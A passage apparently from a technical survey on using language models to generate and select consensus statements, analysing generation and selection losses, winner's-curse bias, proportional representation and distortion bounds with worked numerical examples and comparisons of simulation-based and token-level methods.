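The two parts multiply when expressed as ratios. The pool keeps 5.2/6.0 ≈ 87% of the best possible welfare, the choice keeps 4.9/5.2 ≈ 94% of that, and the product is about 82%. But ratios depend on where the scale starts. If we number the levels from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the three values become 5.0, 4.2 and 3.9, and the product falls to 78%. The differences stay at 0.8 and 0.3, so they are the safer measure for ratings.

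Welfare can also be lost when every query is exact. In both runs of the rail-yard town example, the queries made no mistakes, but the procedure's slate gave voters an average of 3.9 from their matched statements, compared with 4.6 for a slate of the flats and park statements. Under Process 1, the generator never returned the park statement, so the 0.7 difference is a generation loss. Under Algorithm 1, the generator returned it but the procedure rejected it because it had only four approvers, so the same difference is a selection loss.

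### How much selection can lose

If approval queries are β-accurate, the predicted average for any statement is within β of its true welfare. Choosing the statement with the highest predicted average loses at most 2β compared with the best statement in the pool, because the prediction may be up to β too high for the chosen statement and up to β too low for the best one. With β = 2, the procedure could choose a statement with a true welfare of 2 over one with a true welfare of 6 if both have a predicted average of 4.

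The same doubling appears in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), which represents voters and candidates as vectors. Each voter answers one question, and the combined answers give an estimate of every candidate's welfare. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the candidate with the highest estimate has welfare within 2ε of the best candidate's.

Prediction errors affect the choice only if their averages differ between statements. A predictor that rates every statement one level too low has β = 1 but causes no selection loss, because it leaves the order of the average ratings unchanged. In general, the selection loss is at most the average error for the chosen statement minus the average error for the best one, counting overestimates as positive.

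The limit of 2β allows every voter's error to point the same way. Suppose instead that the errors are independent across voters, average to zero for each statement and never exceed β. They then largely cancel out in the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, lets us derive a tighter limit. With m statements in the pool (m no longer means the required level), the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

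selection loss ≤ 2β√(2 ln(2m/η)/n).

With β = 2, 100 voters, eight statements and η = 0.05, the limit is about 1.36 levels instead of 4. The table shows how the limit changes with the numbers of voters and statements when β and η are held fixed.

| Statements in the pool | 40 voters | 100 voters | 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.15 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 1.63 | 0.52 |

The number of voters matters much more than the number of statements. The bound also requires that the generator doesn't favor statements that the predictor overrates. If the same language model writes the statements and predicts the ratings, it may tend to write statements that it later overrates.

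The assumption that errors average to zero cannot hold at the ends of a rating scale. If the maximum rating is 7, any error in predicting a true rating of 7 must be an underestimate. Suppose a predictor turns every 7 into a 6 and is otherwise right. Half the voters rate one statement at 7 and the other half rate it at 4, so its welfare is 5.5, but its predicted average is 5.0. Another statement gets a 5 from 80% of voters and a 6 from the rest, so its true and predicted averages are both 5.2. The procedure selects the second statement and loses 0.3 in welfare, however many voters there are.

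A bias shared across voters causes the same problem. If a model overrates cautious, diplomatic wording by one level for everyone, a diplomatic statement with a true welfare of 4.5 beats a blunt one with 5.2. Averaging over 10,000 voters instead of 100 makes the procedure more certain to choose the wrong statement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case with no random noise. A model of the wrong form recommends a treatment and predicts an outcome comparable to the best achievable, but the real outcome is zero. Using one part of the data to choose the treatment and another to evaluate it doesn't remove the problem in this case.

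### Why the winner's predicted score is too high

The winning statement's predicted score is too high on average, even when the errors for each statement average to zero, because overrated statements are more likely to win. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as (1 − h²)σκ plus the average of any error that all candidates share. Here σ is the standard deviation of the predicted scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates.

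For eight candidates, κ is about 1.42. Suppose their true welfare varies around 4.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and prediction errors add noise of the same size. Averaging over 100 voters produces this much noise if each prediction is off by two levels, up or down at random. Then h² is 0.5 and σ is about 0.28. On average, the winner has a predicted score of 5.10 but a true welfare of 4.90, while the best statement in the pool has a true welfare of 4.98.

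The overstatement is therefore 0.20, but the selection loss is only 0.08. If all eight statements were equally good, the overstatement would rise to 0.28 and there would be no selection loss. An organiser can't conclude that the procedure chose badly just because real ratings fall short of the winner's predicted score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for randomised experiments. A decision-maker who wants to minimise regret cares only about true outcomes, and picking the best option gives zero regret, however wrong the estimate is.

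The overstatement does limit the average selection loss, however. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that the expected overstatement for K candidates is at most s√(2 ln K), where s measures the scale of the noise, regardless of how the true values vary. For our independent errors, s is β/√n. Which statement in the pool is best doesn't depend on the predictions, so the error in that statement's predicted value averages to zero. The expected selection loss therefore can't exceed the expected overstatement, and is at most β√(2 ln(m)/n). With β = 2, 100 voters and eight statements, this limit is 0.41, compared with 1.36 for the limit that holds 95% of the time.

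A threshold has a similar effect, even with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a candidate whose true score is one standard deviation of the noise below the acceptance threshold. When it is accepted anyway, the noise has inflated its score by 1.53 standard deviations on average. If the threshold in Algorithm 1 is 200 approvers, a statement with an expected count of 190 and a standard deviation of 10 passes about 16% of the time, and its count averages about 205 when it does. The counts on a finished slate therefore tend to exaggerate support.

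*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction for the bias introduced by picking the highest score. The correction adapts to the strength of the selection effect and allows any dependence between the candidates' scores. It can't remove bias that was in the scores before selection, so an organiser still needs real ratings to find out how good the winner is.

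### What the generator never writes

We call a statement good if its welfare is within 0.5 of the best possible. Suppose each draw from the generator is good with probability q. If the m draws are independent, the probability that none is good is (1 − q)^m. With q = 0.1 and m = 20, this is about 12%, so the generation loss is at most 0.5 in the other 88% of runs.

If each independent draw has probability q of producing a good statement, getting the probability of finding none below 5% takes 29 draws when q is 0.1 and 299 when it is 0.01. If q is zero, more draws don't help. A generator's q depends on how "good" is defined, and a stricter definition makes it smaller.

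Statements drawn from a language model may be less varied than this calculation assumes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a model's answers to one prompt often cluster around a few kinds of content and style. Many answers then make the same point in different words, so a pool of 20 statements may contain only three or four ideas.

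Variation in q across topics also raises the chance of failure for a given average q. Suppose a prompt produces a good statement 20% of the time on half of all topics and never on the other half. The average q is still 0.1, but 20 draws now produce no good statement in 51% of cases instead of 12%.

Using several generation methods can help here. Streeter and Golovin, in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, study how to divide effort among activities that each have some chance of completing a task. When attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their failure probabilities. Suppose a second prompt works on exactly the topics where the first fails. Splitting the same total of 20 draws evenly between the two prompts then gives a failure probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, on every topic.

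Algorithm 1's generative query searches for support at a given level instead of a high average, so even an exact query can also miss statements with high welfare and have a generation loss. For example, suppose that among 60 voters, 10 rate a statement 7, 2 rate it 6, 3 rate it 5, 5 rate it 4, 10 rate it 3 and 30 rate it 2. Its welfare is 3.45. It has 10 supporters at level 7, 12 at level 6, 15 at level 5, 20 at level 4, 30 at level 3 and 60 at level 2.

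Now suppose that each of these levels has another statement with the same number of supporters at that level. Those supporters rate it at exactly that level, and everyone else rates it 1. For example, ten voters rate the first of these statements 7, and the other 50 rate it 1. Each of these statements has a welfare of exactly 2.0 and ties with the better statement at its level. An exact generator may return the worse one every time, which leaves a generation loss of at least 1.45 levels.

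We can show that this is the worst case for seven levels. If a share s of voters approves a statement at level ℓ, its welfare is at least 1 + (ℓ − 1)s. Let P be the welfare of the best statement in the pool, minus 1. The generator has found the largest possible support at every level, so at most a share P/(ℓ − 1) of voters can approve any statement at level ℓ. A statement's welfare is the sum of its shares over all levels, and its share at level 1 is always 1. The best possible welfare is therefore at most 1 + P × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6), or 1 + 2.45P. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the pool keeps at least 1/2.45, or 41%, of the best possible welfare. If the generator reaches only a share γ of the best support but is otherwise perfect, the pool keeps at least 41% × γ. An organiser who cares mainly about the average can do better by asking the generator directly for a statement with a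 high average.

### How large the pool should be

Adding statements to a pool cannot increase the generation loss. The selection loss may grow, because the best statement in the pool can improve and the predictor has more chances to overrate one. Whether the chosen statement gets better or worse depends on the predictor's largest errors.

In the example with normally distributed errors, increasing the number of candidates from eight to 100 raises the average welfare of the best statement from 4.98 to 5.20, and that of the chosen statement from 4.90 to 5.05. The selection loss grows from 0.08 to 0.15, but the total loss still falls. The returns diminish quickly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves for a similar model that the best of N samples improves only in proportion to √(2 ln N), and no selection method can do better than picking the best.

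The outcome is different if the generator occasionally writes something that the predictor badly overrates. Suppose the best possible welfare is 6.0, but the generator writes only these kinds of statement:

| Share of draws | True welfare | Predicted welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The procedure chooses the statement with the highest prediction, so a single overrated statement in the pool is enough to win. The average losses are:

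| Statements in the pool | Generation loss | Selection loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.00 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 |
| 40 | 0.54 | 1.36 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.17 | 2.67 |

With 20 statements, the result is no better than with a single draw, and with 100 it is much worse. The generation loss never falls below 0.50, because the generator can't produce a statement better than 5.5. The predictor is correct on 98% of draws, so a test on a small random sample of statements could easily miss the problem.

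*Whether or Where?* (2026) separates three questions about choosing the best of N by an imperfect score: whether the winner's true value eventually falls as N grows, at what N the fall begins, and how fast it is. All three depend on one curve, which gives the average true value at each rank of the score. In our example, this curve drops from 5.5 to 3.0 at the top 2%. As the pool grows, the winner comes from that top end more often, so an organiser should check the predictor there before enlarging the pool.

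*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes penalising candidates whose scores are uncertain. A simple version of this pessimistic rule subtracts a margin of error from each statement's predicted welfare and picks the statement with the highest result. If the margins are valid, the welfare lost relative to the best statement in the pool is at most twice that statement's margin. Under the ordinary rule, which picks the statement with the highest predicted welfare, the loss can be as large as the best statement's margin plus the chosen statement's margin.

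Suppose the margin is 0.3 for the good statements in our example and 3.0 for the overrated ones. The good statements then score 5.2 and the overrated ones 3.0, so the pessimistic rule chooses correctly. But the rule works only if the predictor is less certain about the statements it gets wrong. If it is just as confident about the diplomatic wording it overrates, subtracting a margin doesn't change which statement the rule chooses.

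### Choosing several statements

A simple measure of a slate's welfare is coverage, the number of voters whose approval of at least one statement reaches a fixed level. Coverage is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, so a statement adds no more new voters to a slate that already contains other statements than it would without them.

The usual method is greedy. In each round, it adds the statement that covers the most voters who don't yet have one they approve. With an imperfect generator, the added statement may cover fewer. Goundan and Schulz (2007), in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, analyse problems with so many options that nobody can find the best addition efficiently. They assume a method that finds an addition worth at least a fixed share of the best. A generative query that reaches a share γ of the best support, with no other errors,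 is such a method when we ask it about the uncovered voters. They prove that the greedy slate then covers at least 1 − (1 − γ/k)^k of what the best k statements could cover, which is never less than 1 − e^(−γ).

| γ | Minimum share of the best coverage, 5 statements | Minimum for any number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 39% |

Adding the best k statements to the current slate would close its entire coverage gap to the optimum, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of that gap. The generator finds a statement that closes at least a share γ of that amount, so each round closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap. After k rounds, at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the original gap remains.

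Part of the loss comes from the greedy method, even with exact queries. Suppose there are 100 voters and two places. One statement suits the first 50 voters, another suits the last 50, and a third suits 26 of the first half and 25 of the second. The greedy method takes the third statement first because it covers 51 voters, and can then add at most 25 more, for a total of 76. The other two statements together would have covered all 100.

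If all three statements are in the pool, this loss comes from selection, and the organiser can avoid it. A pool of 20 statements allows only 15,504 slates of five, so a computer can check them all. The greedy rounds still help the organiser decide which voters the generator should write for next.

Errors in predicted approval add a loss in each round. Streeter and Golovin prove that a greedy method keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, minus the sum of the shortfalls in each round. Schwartzman (2024), in *Mini-batch Submodular Maximization*, shows that if each estimated gain is off by at most a fixed amount, the total loss is at most 2k times that amount. As with the 2β bound, the factor of 2 appears because the estimate can be too low for the best addition and too high for the one picked.

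A single bound covers both kinds of error. If each round adds at least a share γ of the best possible gain, minus ε voters, then by the argument about closing the gap, a slate of k statements covers at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the optimum, minus kε voters. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, five places and γ = 0.8, and the best five statements would cover 900 people. With exact predictions, the formula for five statements, 1 − (1 − γ/5)^5, guarantees coverage of 524 people. If every estimate of added coverage can be off by ten voters either way, each round can lose 20, and the guarantee falls by 100 to 424.

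The estimates also have to allow for false approvals, which again take voters out of consideration for all later rounds.

### When welfare and proportionality conflict

*The Price of Justified Representation* notes that there is always a slate that achieves the highest possible coverage and satisfies justified representation. Maximizing the average rating, however, can conflict with proportionality.

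Suppose a town of 100 voters has a budget of 100 words. One 100-word statement gets a 7 from 80 voters and a 1 from the other 20, for an average of 5.8. A slate of two statements, an 80-word one that the majority rates 6 and a 20-word one that the minority rates 4, averages 5.6. The long statement has the higher average, but choosing it violates cBJR, because the 20 minority voters have a 20-word share of the budget and all rate the 20-word statement above the long one. The majority has no such claim to the long statement, because its 100 words would need the support of all 100 voters.

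The missing 0.2 comes from the fairness requirement, so we should count it separately from generator and predictor errors. If the best proportional slate in the pool averages 5.3 and the procedure chooses one that averages 5.1, the total gap of 0.7 consists of 0.2 from proportionality, 0.3 from generation and 0.2 from selection. This breakdown works only if the pool contains a proportional slate.

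The maximum size of the conflict depends on how we measure welfare. *The Price of Justified Representation* counts every approval of a statement on the slate, so a voter who approves ten of them adds ten to the total. By that measure, the best slate that satisfies justified representation can have welfare lower than the optimum by a factor of about √k/2, and for long slates the factor is never much larger.

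For example, a town might have 16 blocs of equal size and 16 places for statements. Four blocs approve the same 16 statements, and each of the other 12 approves only one statement of its own. Choosing the 16 popular statements gives 4 × 16 = 64 bloc approvals. Justified representation requires a place for each of the other 12 blocs' statements, which leaves four places for popular statements and lowers the total to 12 + 4 × 4 = 28.

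The conflict disappears in this town if we count only the one statement that represents each voter. The proportional slate gives all 16 blocs a statement they approve, while the other slate does so for only four. This measure is more sensible for a summary of public opinion, because the four blocs gain little from reading their view in 16 versions. The factor √k/2 is also only 1.1 for a slate of five.

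Other axioms can lose more welfare. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) extends justified representation to candidates of differing quality. One version, threshold-JR, can force a choice with only about 1/k of the best possible welfare. But proportional rules don't have to use every place to satisfy a group's claim. *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) shows that a rule that first selects candidates that groups of voters can pay for, then fills the remaining places suitably, can keep a share of the best welfare on the order of 1/√k, the best possible guarantee of this kind.

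### When only rankings or comparisons are known

An organiser may have only people's rankings of the candidates or their choices between pairs, without any ratings. Suppose 60 voters rate one statement 5 and another 4, while 40 voters rate the first 1 and the second 7. The first wins a vote by 60 to 40, but its average welfare is 3.4, compared with 5.2 for the second. This can happen even when everyone votes accurately, because the votes don't show that the 40 care much more about the choice than the 60.

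Distortion is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the choice, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the votes. For the two statements above, the ratio is about 1.5. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) review the standard results for m candidates when each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Distortion grows as m² under the best deterministic rule and as √m under the best randomised rule.

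Such bounds get worse with every paraphrase added to a pool. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that candidates and voters are points in a d-dimensional space, and that a voter's utility for a candidate depends on how well their points match. Their bounds depend only on d, so adding near-copies of existing candidates does not worsen them. If the rule can use the candidates' positions, the best randomised rule's distortion grows with √d, and a deterministic rule they give has distortion that grows no faster than d³.

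Comparisons can reveal how strongly people feel if their choices are somewhat random. A person who narrowly prefers one statement will sometimes pick the other, while a person with a strong preference rarely will. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use a standard model of such choices, with utilities between 0 and 1. If s is how closely choices follow differences in utility, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee approaches

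(s/2) × (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1)

as the number of comparisons grows. This is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.53 for s = 5, so more consistent choices make the guarantee worse. Earlier work had reached this value for a population as a whole. Brodkey and colleagues achieve it for each of several overlapping groups at once by letting the answer differ between groups.

Predicted ratings avoid distortion if a 6 means the same for every voter, but they introduce the errors behind the 2β bound. Distortion also compares the chosen statement only with the others that people vote on, so a pool of only poor statements can have a distortion of 1 if the best of them is chosen.

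## Other ways to generate candidates, and what they guarantee

The procedures so far rely on a generative query, which prompts one model for a statement that many people would support. Two other methods don't use one. In simulation-augmented generation, many simulated people write their own answers, and the procedure picks a few of those answers. Token-level generation takes every participant's opinion into account each time it adds a word or part of a word.

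### Choosing among the answers of simulated people

Simulation-augmented generation is meant to help chatbots answer contentious questions, such as whether a country should have mandatory military service. The chatbot queries simulations of individual people and writes a reply that reflects their range of views. Each simulation is a language model prompted with information about one real person. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* treats choosing simulations as selecting a slate. Each of n people has one simulation, the simulations' answers are the candidates, and k of these answers go on the slate.

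The paper's axiom, reward PJR+, is named after proportional justified representation. It applies when a group has at least j·n/k members, enough for j places, and some answer not on the slate gives every member utility at least t. The slate must then contain at least j answers that each give some member of the group utility t or more.

If n/k is a whole number, BJR implies this axiom. Under BJR, fewer than n/k members of the group are matched to a statement below t, so more than (j − 1)·n/k are matched to one at t or above. Each place on the slate is matched to only n/k voters, so these members are matched to at least j different places. The converse is false. Suppose there are four voters and two places, a is the only answer that all four approve, and nobody approves b. The slate {a, b} satisfies reward PJR+, but it fails BJR because two voters must be matched to b, and both would prefer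 a second copy of a.

The selection rule resembles Algorithm 1, but it charges people instead of removing them. Each person starts with a budget of 1. The rule gradually lowers a utility threshold from its maximum, and a person approves every answer whose utility to them is at least the threshold. As soon as the approvers of an unselected answer together have n/k left in their budgets, the rule adds that answer to the slate and charges them a total of n/k.

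In the rail-yard town, n/k is 5. Voters 1 to 5 like flats best and voters 7 to 10 like the park best, so their simulations write those answers. Voter 6 rates flats and the mixed plan equally. If voter 6's simulation writes "flats", the rule adds flats at threshold 4, counting voters 1 to 5 as supporters, and then the park at threshold 2, counting everyone else as supporters. If it writes the mixed plan instead, that plan gets the second place on the slate at threshold 3. The slate's average matched utility is therefore either 4.6 or 3.9, depending on this one simulation.

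The proof that the rule satisfies reward PJR+ tracks how much a group spends. If an answer that the whole group rates at t or above is still unselected when the threshold passes t, the group must have less than n/k left. It started with at least j·n/k, so it has spent more than (j − 1)·n/k. Each selected answer costs n/k, so the group's money went to at least j answers, and every member who paid for an answer rates it at t or above.

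This proof requires exact utilities but assumes nothing about the simulations. If they all wrote the same bland answer, any slate would satisfy the guarantee, because the pool would contain nothing better. The guarantee covers only answers that some simulation writes, whereas BJR covers every possible statement.

### The fidelity gap and the prediction error

Asking all n simulations is too slow for a chatbot, so the paper adds an assumption that allows choosing the simulations before they answer. It represents each person and each answer as a direction in a shared space and assumes that a person's utility for an answer is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at 90 degrees. It also assumes that every person has a possible answer that matches them perfectly.

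The system uses a low-compute model to predict where each simulation's answer will lie, applies the selection rule to these predictions, and generates answers from only the k chosen simulations. Two errors can arise. The fidelity gap α is the largest angle between a person and what their simulation writes, and the prediction error η is the largest angle between a predicted and an actual answer.

Now suppose that a group is large enough for j places and that all its members are within an angle θ of some answer in the pool that the system did not choose. (The paper writes β for θ.) Theorem 6 guarantees at least j answers on the slate that are each within

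θ + 2α + 4η

of some member. The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. To get from the true angle between a member and the unchosen answer to the predicted one, we have to allow for α once and η twice, since both positions are predictions. The selection rule then finds j answers whose predicted positions are at least as close to some member's. Getting back from predicted to true angles costs the same again.

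For a group within 20 degrees of an unchosen answer, errors of 10 degrees have these effects:

| Errors | Largest angle | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20° | 0.94 |
| α = 10° | 40° | 0.77 |
| η = 10° | 60° | 0.50 |
| Both | 80° | 0.17 |

All of this is selection loss, because the theorem compares the slate with the pool of answers that all n simulations would have written. We define the pool this way because a run produces only k answers. The fidelity gap causes selection loss because the system uses each simulation's answer to represent the person as a voter. It can also cause generation loss by keeping a person's real view out of the pool, but the theorem doesn't measure that loss.

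The geometry gives some protection against generation loss. If every member of a group is within θ of a statement that no simulation generates, the members are within 2θ of one another, so an answer close to one of them can't be too far from the rest. The paper's proof of a related theorem uses this idea, and the same steps give a bound of 2θ + 3α + 4η for the predictive method against any possible statement.

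With perfect simulations and predictions, a group that would rate an unwritten statement at 0.94 is therefore guaranteed answers that some member rates at 0.77 or more. But a compromise that everyone rates at 0.71 has θ = 45°, so the limit is 90°, where utility is zero. The guarantee therefore protects only groups whose members already think alike, and gives almost no protection to compromises between people who disagree, which generative queries are supposed to find.

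The paper also proves that a random sample of people can stand for a large population. Assuming perfect simulations, the sample needs

ln(2kN/p)/(2ε²)

people, where N is the population, p is the permitted chance of failure and ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs. For 8 billion people, ten places, p = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, this comes to about 16,000. (The paper says roughly 9,000, which fits ε = 0.04.) A group then needs 13% of the population for one place instead of 10%, and the guaranteed angle rises from θ to 4θ. At θ = 20°, that leaves a utility of only 0.17.

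### What the simulation experiments tested

The experiments used two sets of simulated people. One set represented 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, a platform where participants answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. Each simulation was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, prompted with the person's demographics, answers and votes. The original session had only four questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,000 more on related topics for training and testing. The other set represented 4,567 users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

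The paper measured angles with a text embedding, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe had trained it in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) to place texts close together when the same person would endorse both, rather than when they use similar words. A fine-tuned copy served as the predictor that takes little compute.

For each question, the paper tested whether the chosen answers satisfied mPJR+, the geometric form of the axiom that *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) defined. The predictive method passed more often than random selection or k-means, a standard clustering method, in both domains and for every slate size from 3 to 10. The paper shows the pass rates only in a chart. All three methods passed less often as the slate grew, probably because a longer slate has to represent smaller groups. The method that asks every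 simulation first always passes, as the theory requires.

These results concern only η. The paper had no real utilities, so it treated the simulated answers as people's true opinions, which sets α to zero. On Reddit, there is evidence that α is large. When the real user had written that the poster was in the wrong, the simulation gave the opposite verdict in 87% of the cases where both verdicts were clear. A slate can therefore pass the test perfectly even though the critics' view is nearly absent from the pool.

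The embedding adds an error that neither α nor η covers. Given a participant's own text and two statements, the embedding identified the statement the participant rated higher in 68.6% of cases on average across 11 datasets, and in 67.5% on Remesh votes about campus protests. Guessing would get 50%. Blair and colleagues mainly tested whether the embedding ranks statements correctly, and note that they did not focus on whether its distances are calibrated. The theorem adds up angles, so it relies on accurate distances as well as correct rankings.

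Passing the test also doesn't make a slate informative, and in one example a council would probably learn more from the slate that failed. About 80% of the simulations agreed that pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. The predictive method passed with four answers in favour, all of which begin with almost the same words. K-means failed with three in favour and one against, although 80% of the population is entitled to only three of four places. It failed because its answers were too far from the dense cluster of supporters, and the axiom measures distance rather than whether an answer is for or against.

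### Fairness while the text is being written

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, look for a single statement instead of a slate. They treat writing as a path through a tree. At each point, a language model proposes a few possible next tokens, and every complete path is a statement. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of step-by-step decisions.)

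A language model prompted with a participant's opinion represents that participant. The participant's utility for a statement is the probability that this model generates it, which is the product of the statement's token probabilities. The procedure can therefore score an unfinished statement for every participant.

The Nash welfare of a lottery over statements is the product of every participant's expected utility. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so maximizing it favours lotteries that give everyone something.

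A lottery p is in the core if no coalition can do better with its own share of the probability. Formally, there must be no coalition S and other lottery p′ for which

(|S|/n) × U_i(p′) ≥ U_i(p)

for every member i, with strict inequality for at least one. Here U_i is participant i's expected utility.

Suppose three people value only statement X, at 1, and a fourth values only Y, also at 1. Choosing X for certain maximizes the total value, but the fourth person can object, because putting their quarter of the probability on Y would give them 0.25 instead of 0. A fair coin toss between X and Y isn't in the core either, since the other three could put their three quarters on X and get 0.75 each instead of 0.5. Nash welfare is highest when X has a probability of 75% and Y has 25%, and then no coalition can object. If all four also value a compromise statement at 0.75 or more, Nash welfare is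 highest when the lottery chooses it for certain.

A lottery p* that maximizes Nash welfare is always in the core. If we move a little probability from p* to another lottery p′, the logarithm of Nash welfare changes at a rate of Σ U_i(p′)/U_i(p*) − n. This can't be positive at the maximum, so the ratios add up to at most n. But if a coalition S could object, each of its members would have a ratio of at least n/|S|, and one would have more, so the ratios would add up to more than n.

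The core guarantee applies before the draw. In the example without a compromise, the fourth person has a 75% chance of seeing a statement they don't value at all. Drawing four statements to make a slate would still leave Y out 32% of the time, so the lottery cannot replace BJR.

The procedure has to list every statement in the tree to find the best lottery. A tree with 50 tokens and only two options for each would contain about 10¹⁵ statements. Blair and Larson tested the core property using artificial preferences and a tree with three options at each of four steps, which gives 81 statements. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery at any level of polarization, whereas coalitions could increasingly improve on a uniform lottery and on choosing the highest total as polarization rose.

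Grouping tokens into blocks and keeping only some blocks makes the tree smaller. The lottery is then in the core relative to the remaining statements. But Blair and Larson prove that there is no limit on how much Nash welfare this can lose, because the discarded blocks may include the one statement that everybody likes. The core guarantee doesn't account for this loss, which comes entirely from generation.

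### Searching for one statement

Blair and Larson generate a single statement by trying to maximize the utility of the least satisfied participant, where utility is a log probability. They test beam search and finite lookahead. Beam search keeps a fixed number of promising unfinished statements and extends them token by token. Finite lookahead examines all continuations a few tokens ahead, adds the first token of the best one and repeats. Neither method comes with a guarantee. A language model may edit the ending afterwards.

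The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and three questions, each with four or five participants' opinions. It measured each statement's perplexity (1 divided by the typical probability of a token) for the participant whose model gave the statement the lowest probability, so lower scores are better. Beam search averaged 2.87 and lookahead 4.18, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts. The Habermas Machine, which drafts whole statements, puts them to a vote and revises them after critiques, scored 9.67 with the same model.

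Further tests in the appendix are less favourable to searching. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, wrote the statements for five questions, and a second model also scored them. GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods from each participant's point of view, and the last column gives the average worst rank. Five of the methods are shown here:

| Method | Perplexity under Gemma | Perplexity under Llama | Worst rank of six |
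|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 drafts and keeping the best beat both searches on every measure. Beam search beat the best of five drafts when scored by Gemma, which had guided the search, but clearly lost when scored by Llama. This would be expected if the search exploits quirks of the scoring model, as in the winner's curse. Widening the beam from four to eight also made the results worse.

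A larger doubt is whether the utilities match participants' real preferences. Using Fish and colleagues' survey on abortion policy, Blair and Larson compared a statement's average token likelihood with participants' real ratings. The correlation rose as the model was given more text, but they describe it as still somewhat low even with the full opinion.

One statement from the main experiment shows how much likelihood can differ from agreement. Asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two of the five participants wrote that we do. Beam search produced a statement that begins by saying we do not, yet its score for the least satisfied participant was the best of any method on that question. A model can assign a high probability to a sentence because it is fluent and on topic, even if the person the model represents would reject it.

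Small errors also multiply, because utilities are products of token probabilities. If every estimated utility is within a factor κ of the true one, the proof for the core shows that no coalition can use its share to improve every member's true utility by more than a factor of κ². If each token's probability may be wrong by a factor of 1.1, then κ can reach 17 for a 30-token statement, and κ² is about 300. The core guarantee therefore holds exactly for the models' probabilities but can be very weak for people's true utilities.

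### What each method needs to get right

The query-based procedure guarantees (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR without assuming that opinions have any particular structure, but it needs a generator that finds enough support for every group and length limit. The other two methods remove this requirement by adding assumptions or covering fewer statements.

| | Query-based procedure | Simulated people | Token-level lottery |
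|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A slate | A slate | One statement drawn at random |
| Statements the guarantee covers | All that fit the budget | The simulations' answers, and others for close-knit groups | Those in the tree |
| What must be accurate | The generator's support and the predicted ratings | The simulations, the predicted positions and the embedding | The probability of every statement under each person's model |
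| Cost of errors | 2β + δ levels, and groups 1/(γμ) times as large | An angle of 2α + 4η | A factor of κ² |

Two blocs might both accept a compromise that none of their members would propose. If the generative query doesn't produce it, γ falls and the guarantee weakens with it. Simulated people won't write it, and the blocs are too far apart for the geometric limit to help, so the slate can satisfy reward PJR+ exactly while leaving out the compromise. The Nash lottery will favour the compromise if it is in the tree, but the lottery's core guarantee is the same either way.

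All three methods have a problem when the model misjudges a minority's views. In the query-based procedure, the misjudgement raises β. With simulated people, it raises α, and the minority's real view may never enter the pool. In the token-level lottery, the minority's share of the probability goes to statements to which its members' models assign high probability, and these may not be the statements the members want.

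Some of these errors are also easier to measure than others. An organiser can measure η by having all the simulations answer some test questions and comparing the results with the predictions, which takes computing time but no participants. Measuring α, β or κ requires real people's judgments, and even those can't establish γ.

An organiser can combine these ways of writing candidates. Algorithm 1's pool can include the answers of simulated people and the results of a token-level search alongside the generative query's outputs, because extra candidates within the length limit don't weaken the algorithm's guarantee as long as β holds for them too.

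## Measuring the errors of a language-model system

The basic test of an approval query is to hide a rating that a voter gave, predict it with the model and compare the two. Generative queries are harder to test because nobody knows the best possible statement. An organiser can still have voters rate both generated statements and ones that people wrote, then compare the ratings to estimate the generation loss and the selection loss.

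### Predicting a hidden rating

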